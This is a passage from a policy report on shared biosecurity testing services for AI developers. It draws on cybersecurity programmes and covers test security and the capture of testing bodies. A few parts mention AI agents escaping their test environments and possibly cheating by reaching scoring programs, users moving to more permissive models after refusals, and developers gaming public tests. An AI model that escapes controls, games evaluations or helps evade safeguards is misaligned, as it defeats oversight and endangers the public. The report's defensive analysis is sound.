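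Mail Check offers a better test, because NCSC also tracked organisations that could not use it. Over 2021, the share of organisations with an enforced policy against forged email rose by 3 to 17 percentage points in nine groups eligible for Mail Check. Among 235 private infrastructure companies that were not eligible, it rose by 12 points, from 30% to 42%, which was more than in six of the nine eligible groups.

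The comparison is imperfect because central government departments started at 86%, with little room to improve, and NCSC ran an email security campaign that may have reached the private companies. Even so, the figures provide little evidence that Mail Check caused most of the improvement among its users.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* reports positive trends among nearly 3,500 organisations that enrolled in the agency's scanning before April 2022, both in fixing known flaws and in keeping exploitable services off the internet. The analysis has a similar problem because it included only enrolled organisations, so it can't show how they would have done without the scans.

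The evidence is stronger for NCSC's takedown service, which asks hosting companies to remove malicious sites. In January 2021, Namecheap hosted nearly 70% of the phishing campaigns that imitated the British government. NCSC showed Namecheap how long these campaigns stayed online, and by April the median had fallen from 66 hours to less than 2. Namecheap was already changing how it handled complaints, so NCSC probably deserves only part of the credit.

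The phishers then spread to other hosts. Over the whole year, the median campaign imitating the British government lasted 14.3 hours, compared with 21.2 hours in 2020, a much smaller improvement than at Namecheap. A similar shift between AI models could limit the value of safeguards on any one of them. The operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case moved its biology requests to more permissive models after Claude refused them.

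Encryption has improved more than anything else these services tried to change. According to Willison, encryption protected 39% of Firefox traffic at the start of 2016 and about 80% in late 2025. Aas says that more than 95% of page loads are encrypted in many parts of the world, but that Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit.

### What happened when funding or political support ended

MS-ISAC began receiving federal money in 2005, which allowed it to offer free membership, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with it. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, paid for the affected services itself from March until the end of September, according to its *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ*. It then began charging fees.

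Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that after the fees were introduced, membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70%. The fees were not the only cause. Some states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived, and Kentucky left because it judged that membership was not worth the money. Still, a programme that starts free and later charges will probably lose many of its smallest users.

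More than half of the remaining members are local bodies in 15 states that pay the membership fees for all their localities. The Center for Internet Security also gives free or discounted membership to 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million. It has cut MS-ISAC's staff, and new members now take a self-guided website tour instead of being welcomed by an employee.

Restoring the money has proved difficult. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says states can pay the fees from a federal grant programme. But SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance* reports that the programme expired in September 2025 and Congress had not renewed it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed giving MS-ISAC $50 million a year, but he had not said when he would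 formally introduce the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*.

The CVE programme had a much shorter crisis. The nonprofit MITRE has run it under a federal contract since 1999. In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that the contract was about to expire with no renewal. The existing catalogue would have stayed online, but MITRE would have added no new flaws after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). A MITRE vice president warned that a lapse would also harm national databases, security tools and the teams that respond to attacks.

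CISA acted at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reports that CISA used an option to extend the $57.8 million contract by 11 months. Meanwhile, supporters launched a CVE Foundation as a possible new home for the programme, according to Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home*. In January 2026 the programme's board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March", longform.social (2026) reports.

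CVE regained its funding in about a day, while MS-ISAC still had not after more than a year. A likely reason is that large companies and governments around the world rely on CVE and had no substitute ready. MS-ISAC's members were mostly small local governments, which are easier to ignore. A biosecurity service used only by smaller developers would be in a similar position to MS-ISAC. Its funding would be more secure if large companies also depended on part of the service.

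NCSC deliberately closed two of its services, Mail Check and its website scanner, Web Check. In *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* (August 2024), senior NCSC officials Whitehouse and Ellison announced that the agency would supply only what the market could not and would aim to hand over most successful new services within three years. Under this policy, NCSC decided to retire both tools by 31 March 2026 and told users to find commercial replacements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025).

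The policy is reasonable where good replacements exist, and NCSC's trial had found a "thriving" market that included some free products. But many of the participants who were unsure about using such a product again were worried about cost. Powar (2026) says in *Active Cyber Defence* that the closures left thousands of public bodies unable to see how well they were protected against forged email. His company sells a replacement, so he has an interest in making this claim. Users of NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to threats on their networks, still receive some of the same findings. The service had 13,178 members in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*.

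No comparable market exists yet for biological evaluations, so a public body that promised to hand over its testing within three years might find nobody to take it on.

Let's Encrypt relies on donations rather than a government contract. ISRG's *Annual Reports* describes the organisation as funded entirely by charitable contributions, and ISRG (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people have donated since 2015. ISRG has also announced €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to prepare for quantum computers that could break current encryption. A testing centre would find it harder to rely on donations because it would have to pay biologists every month, whereas software does nearly all of Let's Encrypt's work.

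Legal protection can expire, just as funding can. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats now depends on a stopgap that ends on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035.

### Software flaws and biological hazards

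When a software company learns of a flaw, it normally writes a patch and publishes it with a description of the flaw. Attackers read the description too, but users can protect themselves by installing the patch. Many are slow to do so. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in its Exchange mail server in March 2021, and by the end of the year NCSC's takedown service had found 2,920 compromised Exchange servers in Britain. The agency was also still blocking Conficker, a worm that first spread in 2008.

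Biological hazards can't be patched the way software can. If a researcher publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, nobody can withdraw it, and developing and distributing a vaccine would take months at best. Screening DNA orders is only a partial defence.

Some weaknesses in AI models are much closer to software flaws, so what a public body can safely publish depends on the finding:

| Finding | Can the developer fix it? | What a public catalogue could include |
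|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on a hosted model | Usually | The model version, how serious the problem was and when the developer fixed it |
| Refusals that users can easily remove from an open-weight model | Only in the next release | The model version and a general description |
| Dangerous help with a particular biological step | Yes if the model is hosted, no if the weights are public | Nothing about the step itself, and perhaps no entry at all |

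Biological evaluations are also much more expensive. Warner's bill would spend $50 million a year on a service that used to reach about 19,000 organisations, or roughly $2,600 each. At the earlier estimate of $250,000, one full biological evaluation costs about 95 times that much.

Automated biology tests cost far less than expert red-teaming. Running BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals, once a week for a year would cost about $14,000 per model, while a weekly 100-hour red-teaming exercise would cost $520,000. A provider can therefore monitor many hosted models for changes in their refusals, as CISA monitors networks, but can afford expert testing only occasionally.

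Developers also have less to gain from a biosecurity service than towns have from a cybersecurity service. A town that fixes a security flaw reduces its own risk of a ransomware attack, while a developer that prevents biological misuse mostly protects strangers. Many towns gave up MS-ISAC when they had to pay for it, even though it protected their own hospitals and water systems. Developers are probably even less likely to pay for a biosecurity service, and some may not bother with a free one.

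Cybersecurity programmes have dealt with weak incentives by involving organisations that small users already depend on. Internet providers block malicious sites for their customers. Insurers consider membership of groups like MS-ISAC when they insure local governments. The British government is launching a voluntary pledge for companies to join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials, a basic security standard, throughout their supply chains (DSIT, 2026). Cloud companies and large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers if a free way to comply already existed.

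There are also far fewer AI developers than organisations that need scanning. A biology classifier with a first-year cost of $400,000 would cost about $22 per user if 18,574 organisations shared it. It would cost about $14,000 per developer if the users were the developers of the 28 or so new open-weight model families that appear each year. That is still much less than the $200,000 a developer would spend to build its own.

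One advantage of having few users is that staff can approach each of them. A British government security team did this for Web Check and reached every ministerial and non-ministerial department that hosts its own public website. At four hours per model family, one person could contact the developers of 28 families in about three weeks. Reaching the university groups that developed most of the 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's survey would take longer, but a funder could start with those behind the most capable models.

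### Which biosecurity services resemble the successes

| Biosecurity service | Nearest precedent | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | CISA's scanning | Close, if the provider runs the test and keeps the questions |
| Classifiers that hosting companies switch on | Let's Encrypt, Share and Defend | Close in delivery, but the classifiers make too many mistakes |
| Base models trained on filtered data | Let's Encrypt | Fairly close, since developers who adapt the model get the protection automatically |
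| Catalogue of safeguard failures | CVE | Close for hosted models, poor for hazards that nobody can fix |
| Warnings about banned users | MS-ISAC, Early Warning | Partial, because the sender must check who receives them |
| Expert red-teaming and laboratory trials | None of the five | Poor, because people do most of the work |

Automated tests are the easiest of these services to copy. Organisations enrol in CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* by email, and a biosecurity provider could make its own sign-up almost as simple. It could then run a private test on each new version of a hosted model and send the developer the scores. For open-weight models, a model-sharing site could offer the test before the developer makes the files public.

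NCSC's trial suggests that the provider should also explain exactly what it will do. Companies in the trial used words such as "passive" in conflicting ways, and some avoided "scanning" because it alarmed customers. An AI developer will want to know whether the provider keeps a copy of the weights, who sees the results, and whether the provider reports bad scores to a regulator. Answering those questions on one page could increase uptake more than a longer description of the test would.

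Default safeguards could reach the most developers, but current biology classifiers are not good enough to switch on for everyone. A security certificate seldom interferes with a website's ordinary work, whereas Llama Guard 4 blocked 55% of routine biology tasks in LatchBio's test. A hosting company that made biologists use it would soon have to switch it off. Funders should first pay for a better classifier, then ask hosting companies to make it the default.

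A common catalogue would help if companies, testers and researchers are describing the same weakness under different names. Each entry could include an identifier, the affected model versions and a general description, with any dangerous details kept in a restricted annex. Two people could probably run it at first, for about $400,000 a year. The CVE crisis is a good reason not to depend on a single contract, and to give another organisation a copy of the catalogue and the right to continue it.

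Red-teaming and laboratory trials will stay scarce whatever the provider copies from cybersecurity, but the British trial suggests one way to get more out of them. Security staff told NCSC that their managers agreed to fix problems once they heard the agency was involved. An engineer at a small AI company may have similar trouble persuading the chief executive to delay a release, and a biologist's findings would be harder to dismiss if a government agency issued them.

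## Keeping test material and model weights secure

A public testing programme would hold dangerous questions, unreleased models and lists of models' weaknesses from many organisations, so a single theft could expose all of them. But stricter security would make the service harder for small developers to use.

### What can leak, and who is harmed

The harm from leaked test questions depends on what they contain. A leak of harmless questions mainly hurts people who rely on the scores, because developers can train on the questions and the test stops measuring ability. If the material would help an attacker, the leak puts the public at risk, and writing new questions doesn't undo the damage. Models' answers can be more dangerous to leak than the questions. The refusal study by Marshall and colleagues produced about 207,000 responses to hazardous prompts. Many are refusals or mistakes, but a tester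 should protect the whole archive as carefully as the test, or delete what it no longer needs.

A leak of unreleased weights first harms the developer. The 15-person company in the earlier examples spent about $5.6 million on computing, and a thief could run its model for free. If the company had planned to keep the model on its own servers behind a classifier, the public would lose that protection too. Stealing a version without refusals would save the thief little work, since removing them costs a few hundred dollars. A company about to publish its weights has less to lose, unless the test would have persuaded it to cancel the release.

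Protecting the weights achieves little if the developer publishes the code and training data. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with both, and enough computing power, can produce an equivalent model. That computing power costs less than $100 for university biology models that took a day to train on one chip.

Findings about which models are most dangerous help attackers choose one and can drive away the developer's customers. How much the findings help depends on how easily an attacker could have identified those models without them. Marshall and colleagues run a public tracker that shows which models refuse least. Six models combined answered 97.5% of the hazardous prompts, barely more than the most permissive of them answered alone. But so many models refused fewer than 30% of the prompts that an attacker could find a permissive one by trying a few.

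A specific gap in many models' refusals is harder to discover. Marshall and colleagues found one subject on which most of the 52 models answered every hazardous prompt, and they identified it only by a code. This is a sensible compromise because customers can still compare refusal rates, and SecureBio can tell developers privately which subject to fix.

### Public, gated and held-out tests

A provider can publish a test, share it only with vetted applicants, or run it for developers. Each option protects the questions better than the one before, but fewer developers can use the test. If the provider runs the test, it also needs access to the developers' models.

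| Test | How a developer uses it | Who misses out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (public) | Downloads the questions | Nobody | Anyone can train on it |
| BioTIER (gated) | Applies to SecureBio, then runs the test | Applicants who fail the check or never hear of it | Every approved applicant may leak it |
| ABC-Bench (partly redacted) | Reads the published tasks, except for one sensitive prompt | Outsiders who want to repeat the sensitive task | Outsiders can't check that result |
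| DualChem (held out) | Lets the tester question the model | Developers that the tester doesn't choose | The developer has to trust the tester's marking |

Marshall and colleagues write that the biology questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test from 2024, have become a common proxy for dangerous ability, and that researchers also use them as a target when trying to remove knowledge from a model. A low score may therefore mean that the developer trained the model to do badly on WMDP without removing related knowledge.

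Gated tests can have the same problem, so SecureBio withholds some BioTIER prompts. If a model scored 80% on 100 distributed questions and 60% on 100 similar withheld questions, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance, and the developer would probably have trained on the test. SecureBio offers the study's data to organisations with a track record in AI safety research, which a new company may not have. Developers can apply separately for the test itself.

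A neutral body can also manage access to dangerous research material. Carter and Butchello describe how Microsoft did this with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation. After a study of weaknesses in DNA screening produced data and tools that could help someone evade screening, the two organisations announced a system of tiered access. Under a similar arrangement for test questions, a small developer would not have to ask a competitor for permission.

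Redaction takes less work than gating because nobody has to check applicants. Liu and colleagues left one prompt out of their ABC-Bench paper. They acknowledged that publishing such tests can draw attention to dangerous ideas, but judged that the benefits of testing outweighed this risk. They also argued that the tasks cover abilities already described in public literature. That argument is weaker for the task whose prompt they withheld, since they report that no published protocol exists for it.

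Scale AI's policy chief told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has an interest in selling such tests, but WMDP's history supports the point. Questions are hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send them there and the developer could record them. One round of testing could expose the whole set unless the developer agrees not to keep records or the tester replaces the questions afterwards.

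The tester can avoid this by running the weights on its own computers, but then the developer has to trust the tester with its most valuable asset. A large company may have lawyers to negotiate the terms and engineers to inspect the tester's security. A small company needs a standard agreement and an independent report on the tester's security, short enough to read in an afternoon.

### Five holders and fifty

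If each organisation holding a secret test has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n holders that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5% for five holders and 39% for 50. Over five years, the chance rises to about 22% for five holders and 92% for 50.

If a test's questions are not dangerous, the provider can treat leaks as a running cost. At five expert hours per question, replacing 500 questions would cost $250,000. If the provider noticed every leak and replaced the test at most once a year, it would spend an average of about $12,000 a year with five holders and $99,000 with 50. Each additional holder would add about $1,900 a year. Sharing the test is worth this cost if each developer would otherwise spend $50,000 on 100 questions of its own.

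The same calculation would be misleading for material that could help an attacker, because a leak would harm the public and nobody could reverse it. Such material should stay with very few holders, and developers should send their models to those holders for testing.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence leaves out several things:

- Holders may use the same cloud company or download the test from the same website. A single break-in could then expose every copy.
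- Attackers choose their targets. They are likely to try the least secure holder first, and a test that 50 companies use is better known than one that five use.
- A holder with 1,000 employees may have more people who could leak the test than a holder with ten, but it probably also has better security staff.
- A leak that the provider discovers in a day does less harm than one it never discovers, since developers will go on trusting the scores.

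Better security can make up for wider distribution. If each holder's yearly chance of a leak fell from 1% to 0.1%, 50 holders would together have about a 5% chance of a leak each year, about the same as five holders at 1%.

### Models that leak their own tests

In agent tests, the model itself can cause a leak. CNA has reported that AI agents have escaped their developers' controls, so testers can't assume that a model will stay inside the test environment. A model that reached the scoring program or the answers could also cheat, so testers should keep both on a separate machine.

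A model can also leak questions without escaping. It may copy part of a confidential question into a web search, and the search company may keep a record. ABC-Bench, for example, gives models web search for two of its three tasks. The tester can avoid this by giving the model saved copies of useful pages instead of a live connection.

Before each agent test, an engineer should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. This takes perhaps a day, or $800 of staff time. A public provider could maintain one well-checked environment so that small developers don't each have to build their own. The testing agreement should also state who pays if the model damages someone else's systems, because the claim might bankrupt a small company.

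### The Homeland Security breach

Governments can also fail to protect shared information. *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) first reported in June that hackers had entered the Homeland Security Information Network, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to exchange sensitive but unclassified information with other agencies, foreign police and companies. The intruder targeted the network's servers and a document-sharing system, according to *DHS Launches Probe Into HSIN Cyber Incident* (Edwards, 2026). In early July it was still unclear who the intruder was and whether they had taken any information.

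*DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that suspicious activity appeared around mid-to-late May, but department officials twice dismissed it as a false alarm before confirming the breach.

DHS's *Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03* (2024) found that an earlier failure in the same network was caused by a developer's technical error, not hackers. The error opened the network's intelligence section to people without approval. The exposure lasted from March to May 2023, and some of the records were accessed, according to Security Magazine. The inquiry report did not assess the effect on the other agencies that had shared the information.

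These failures matter for biosecurity because the AI Action Plan gave the same department a leading role in the proposed AI information-sharing centre. Much of what the centre would handle, such as jailbreaks and test results from private companies, would probably be unclassified but could still be sensitive. CNA's *US Department of Homeland Security says it is probing a cyber breach* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that the information in the breached network was "highly sensitive" even though it was not classified.

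A biosecurity service could limit the damage from a similar breach by keeping its most sensitive findings off any general-purpose network and deleting them once developers have acted on them. It should also record who contributed what, and promise to tell contributors within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, if a breach may have exposed their information. A small developer could then warn its customers or change its safeguards.

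### Controls that a small team can manage

| Control | What the developer has to do | Estimated cost to the developer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant check | Prove its identity and explain why it needs the test | $800, plus the wait | An approved user shares a login |
| Secure room | Send an employee to the tester's site for two days | $3,000 | The employee remembers the questions |
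| Secure enclave | Prepare the model to run on protected hardware | $8,000 | The hardware or software has a flaw |
| Marked copy | Keep its copy separate from others | Almost nothing | The copy leaks anyway |
| Short-lived access | Finish the test before access ends | Some scheduling, and a new request for each retest | Someone copies the material in time |

Checking an applicant's identity is easier than judging its intentions. Marshall and colleagues list this among the obstacles to giving verified scientists wider access to models, along with shared and faked credentials. Slow decisions can also exclude a small developer. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and hard to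 appeal. A company two weeks from releasing a model can't wait that long. A testing provider could promise a decision within ten working days, give reasons for a refusal, and let an independent person hear appeals.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's administrators can't look into. The developer encrypts its weights and the tester encrypts its questions, and the hardware decrypts both only inside the enclave. The test runs there and only the scores come out, so in principle neither side has to trust the other with its secrets. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the technique needs specialised hardware that many academics lack, and that durably hiding sensitive data during research remains an unsolved problem. The $8,000 in the table covers two weeks of an engineer's time and assumes the provider supplies the hardware.

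Marking means giving each holder a slightly different copy of the test so that the provider can trace a leak. If ten questions each have two equally good wordings, the provider can make 1,024 different copies. A thief could remove the marks by rewording the questions, and a dishonest holder could copy another holder's marks to try to frame it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in watermarks for biological data. Finding a holder's marks in a leaked copy is therefore a reason to investigate that holder, but not proof that it leaked the test.

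Short-lived access could reduce the risk more than any of these measures. If a developer can see the questions for two weeks a year instead of all year, and its chance of leaking them falls in proportion, a 1% yearly chance becomes about 0.04%. The yearly chance of at least one leak among 50 holders then falls from 39% to about 2%. This works only if the questions stay on the provider's computers, since a developer that downloaded a copy would still have it after its access expired.

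Limits on downloads protect model weights much better than they protect test questions. The 15-person company's model has 30 billion parameters and would take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A tester that let only one gigabyte a day leave its system would have about two months to notice a theft before all the weights were gone. A test of a few hundred text questions takes up less than a megabyte, so a thief could send it in one email.

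Monitoring for unusual behaviour would help catch such thefts, but it causes false alarms when the provider doesn't know what normal use looks like. A provider with 50 users can telephone the user after each alarm. Checks that recognise people by how they type or move a mouse would suit small developers badly. Bloomfield and colleagues say these checks need months of observation, and a company that logs in for two weeks a year would never build up a long enough record.

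### Proposed security levels for pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could train a biological AI model. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it and adds more. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Main added controls |
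|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost anything else in biology | Everyone | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | People with accredited identities | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread and cause disease | People with approval for a particular use | A trusted research environment |
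| BDL-4 | How variants become more dangerous than known natural strains | People who pass screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

In a trusted research environment, approved researchers run their code where the data is held and can take out only results that someone has checked. English health researchers already study patient records this way through the OpenSAFELY system. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the existing examples do not involve large AI training runs, which would need far more computing.

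The scheme would apply only to newly created data, so anyone could still download the viral sequences that are already public. Its higher levels mostly cover experiments that measure what a virus does, because it assumes that models can't easily work this out from genetic sequences alone. That assumption may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models already predict how well viruses will replicate and survive from sequences alone, and say the levels would need revision if models can generalise widely from such data. The filtering experiments by Maiwald and colleagues give the scheme some support, though Maiwald and Crook worked on both papers.

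The scheme might let small developers build in fewer safeguards, because releasing a model's weights is less dangerous if attackers can't get the data needed to retrain it for harm. Most developers would never notice the controls, because BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

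University groups that study dangerous viruses would bear most of the burden. They would have to classify their data before collecting it and wait for a committee to review the classification. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed timetable for these reviews, a right of appeal, and public money to build a research environment that small laboratories can use. They would also stop researchers from taking the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data out of this environment. A laboratory that wanted to share such a model would have to let others use it through a hosted service, like the one Carter and Butchello want funders to subsidise.

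## Paying for shared services without losing independence

A testing body also has to report its findings honestly, which is harder when the companies it tests provide its money or its access to models. Capture happens when a public or shared body comes to favour the interests of those it tests or those who fund it, and it seldom involves bribery. A tester that hopes for another contract may understate a danger, and engineers from large companies may write their own methods into a standard because they know no others.

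### Five routes to capture

| Route | How it works | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The tester fears losing a client or donor | Paying clients get milder findings than other developers with similar models |
| Access to models | The company decides what the tester sees and for how long | Reports don't say what access the tester requested and failed to get |
| Staff moves | Testers come from the companies they test, or hope to work there | Staff assess a recent or future employer |
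| Standards | The companies that must follow a standard draft it | The standard matches what large companies already do, and comments from small ones change nothing |
| Political pressure | Officials can dismiss the director or stop a report | Directors leave suddenly, or reports stop without a published reason |

None of these signs proves capture, since a rich company may get good results because its safeguards are good. Research on credit ratings suggests a better check on the influence of money. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. A funder could similarly pay an unconnected tester to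 repeat some of a testing body's evaluations and see whether the two disagree most about the body's largest clients.

### The Frontier Model Forum and an older industry database

The Frontier Model Forum gets its money from the companies whose safety practices it describes, and it drafts guidance that their competitors may have to follow. Its defence is that these companies have most of the relevant knowledge. They see attempts at misuse that nobody else sees, and they employ many of the people who have built a working classifier. They can also pay for research that no small developer could afford.

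In October 2023 the Forum and several philanthropists announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside research on testing advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied part of the money. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers. The fund lost that protection when Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. A founding agreement could prevent this by naming a second independent administrator to take over if the first one closes.

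The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a good example of how to accept industry money, because the Forum helped pay for it but did not control the design. The result was convenient for AI companies, so readers would have had much more reason to doubt it if the companies had chosen the tasks.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in 2017, has been sharing safety tools for longer. Its main tool is a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. When one member finds a video, it can add the hash so that other members can look for copies on their own services. A small platform can use the work of the large companies' analysts without hiring its own.

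Everyone who used the database also inherited the founders' choices. At first it mostly covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list, mainly Islamist ones. GIFCT widened the rules in 2021 after criticism. Outsiders could not inspect the entries, so they could not tell how many were wrong. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called arrangements like this "content cartels". A biology classifier from large AI companies could have the same problem, because small developers would adopt the companies' view of which research is dangerous without being able to examine the training examples.

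GIFCT is now a separate nonprofit, but member companies fill its operating board, while governments and civil society groups only advise. Still, each member decides for itself what to remove, and small companies can get help meeting the membership conditions. Without the founders, there might have been no shared database. A biosecurity body could keep those benefits and avoid some of the problems by letting independent biologists check a random sample of its examples each year and by giving smaller developers and outside scientists a majority of board votes.

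### Nonprofits and their two kinds of dependence

Nonprofit testers often rely on a few philanthropies. These funders have no model to sell, but they usually chose biosecurity because they believe the danger is serious, so a tester may worry that reassuring results will make its next grant less likely. Publishing such results is a useful sign of independence. Hong and colleagues published reassuring results from a trial that Sentinel Bio had helped to pay for.

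Nonprofits also need AI companies' permission to test hosted models before release. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the leading companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A tester that criticises a company harshly may therefore lose the chance to examine its next model. The argument for accepting limited access is that it is better than none, since outsiders have no legal right to test most unreleased models.

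Every report should include a short statement of access, which costs almost nothing to add. It should list the model versions the tester examined, how long the tester had, what it requested but did not get, and whether the company could delay publication. Testers can also balance their work on unreleased models by testing published open-weight models, which they can examine without permission. For example, SaferAI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2.

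SecureBio works for governments as well as laboratories, so it depends less on any one client. However, the laboratories might all prefer a test that is easy to pass. SecureBio's public tracker of refusals is some evidence that commercial ties have not stopped it from publishing unwelcome results.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company that later built the chemistry test DualChem with CAISSI. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Meta therefore has a large financial interest in a company that helps measure its competitors' models. Some of those competitors reportedly cut back their business with Scale after the deal.

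Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, and there is no public evidence that Scale has favoured Meta in its tests. CAISSI chose the subject of DualChem, and a contractor with Scale's access to specialists can build a test faster than a small government office. These are good reasons to keep using contractors, but they don't justify letting a contractor mark its shareholder's models. CAISSI could mark those models' answers itself and state the shareholding next to any published score.

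### Who controls CAISSI

Taxpayers fund CAISI, so the companies it tests can't threaten to withdraw its funding. The main concern is political pressure. The Trump administration renamed the centre in June 2025 and dropped the word "safety". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre's main duties seemed much the same. A new government is also entitled to set new priorities, so the change is less worrying than the events of 2026.

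In April, the White House asked the centre's new director to resign a few days after he started. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought he was dismissed because of the administration's feud with that company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The White House also had the centre remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

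The next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, is now also the centre's acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

In October, CNA relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. The Associated Press report of 8 November describes a looser arrangement, in which the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

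Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. There is good evidence that political appointees have decided who leads CAISSI and whether it may publish, but none of these reports shows that anyone has changed a test result. With publication halted, outsiders would be unlikely to notice a changed result.

The administration also has arguments in its favour. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Security agencies also have information about threats that civilian testers lack. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security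 clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill, which covers biological weapons, would require developers of the most powerful models to give the National Security Agency access before release.

These arguments support secrecy about dangerous details and intelligence sources, but they don't justify withholding the fact that a test took place or a general statement of the result. Congress could require CAISSI to publish both within, say, 60 days, or give an independent inspector a written reason for the delay. A fixed term for the director would also help, but a duty to publish may last longer because the Supreme Court has, since 2020, limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

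OpenAI wants CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. It may want this because the centre's tests are competent, because they are lenient, or because it would prefer one federal tester to many state ones. Published reports would help outsiders decide between these explanations. Small developers also need them to check whether companies with White House connections get better treatment.

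### Factory audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to reduce capture comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

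But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233:

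1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

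Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This result also suggests that certificates and rotation are weak protection when the client can still choose a lenient auditor.

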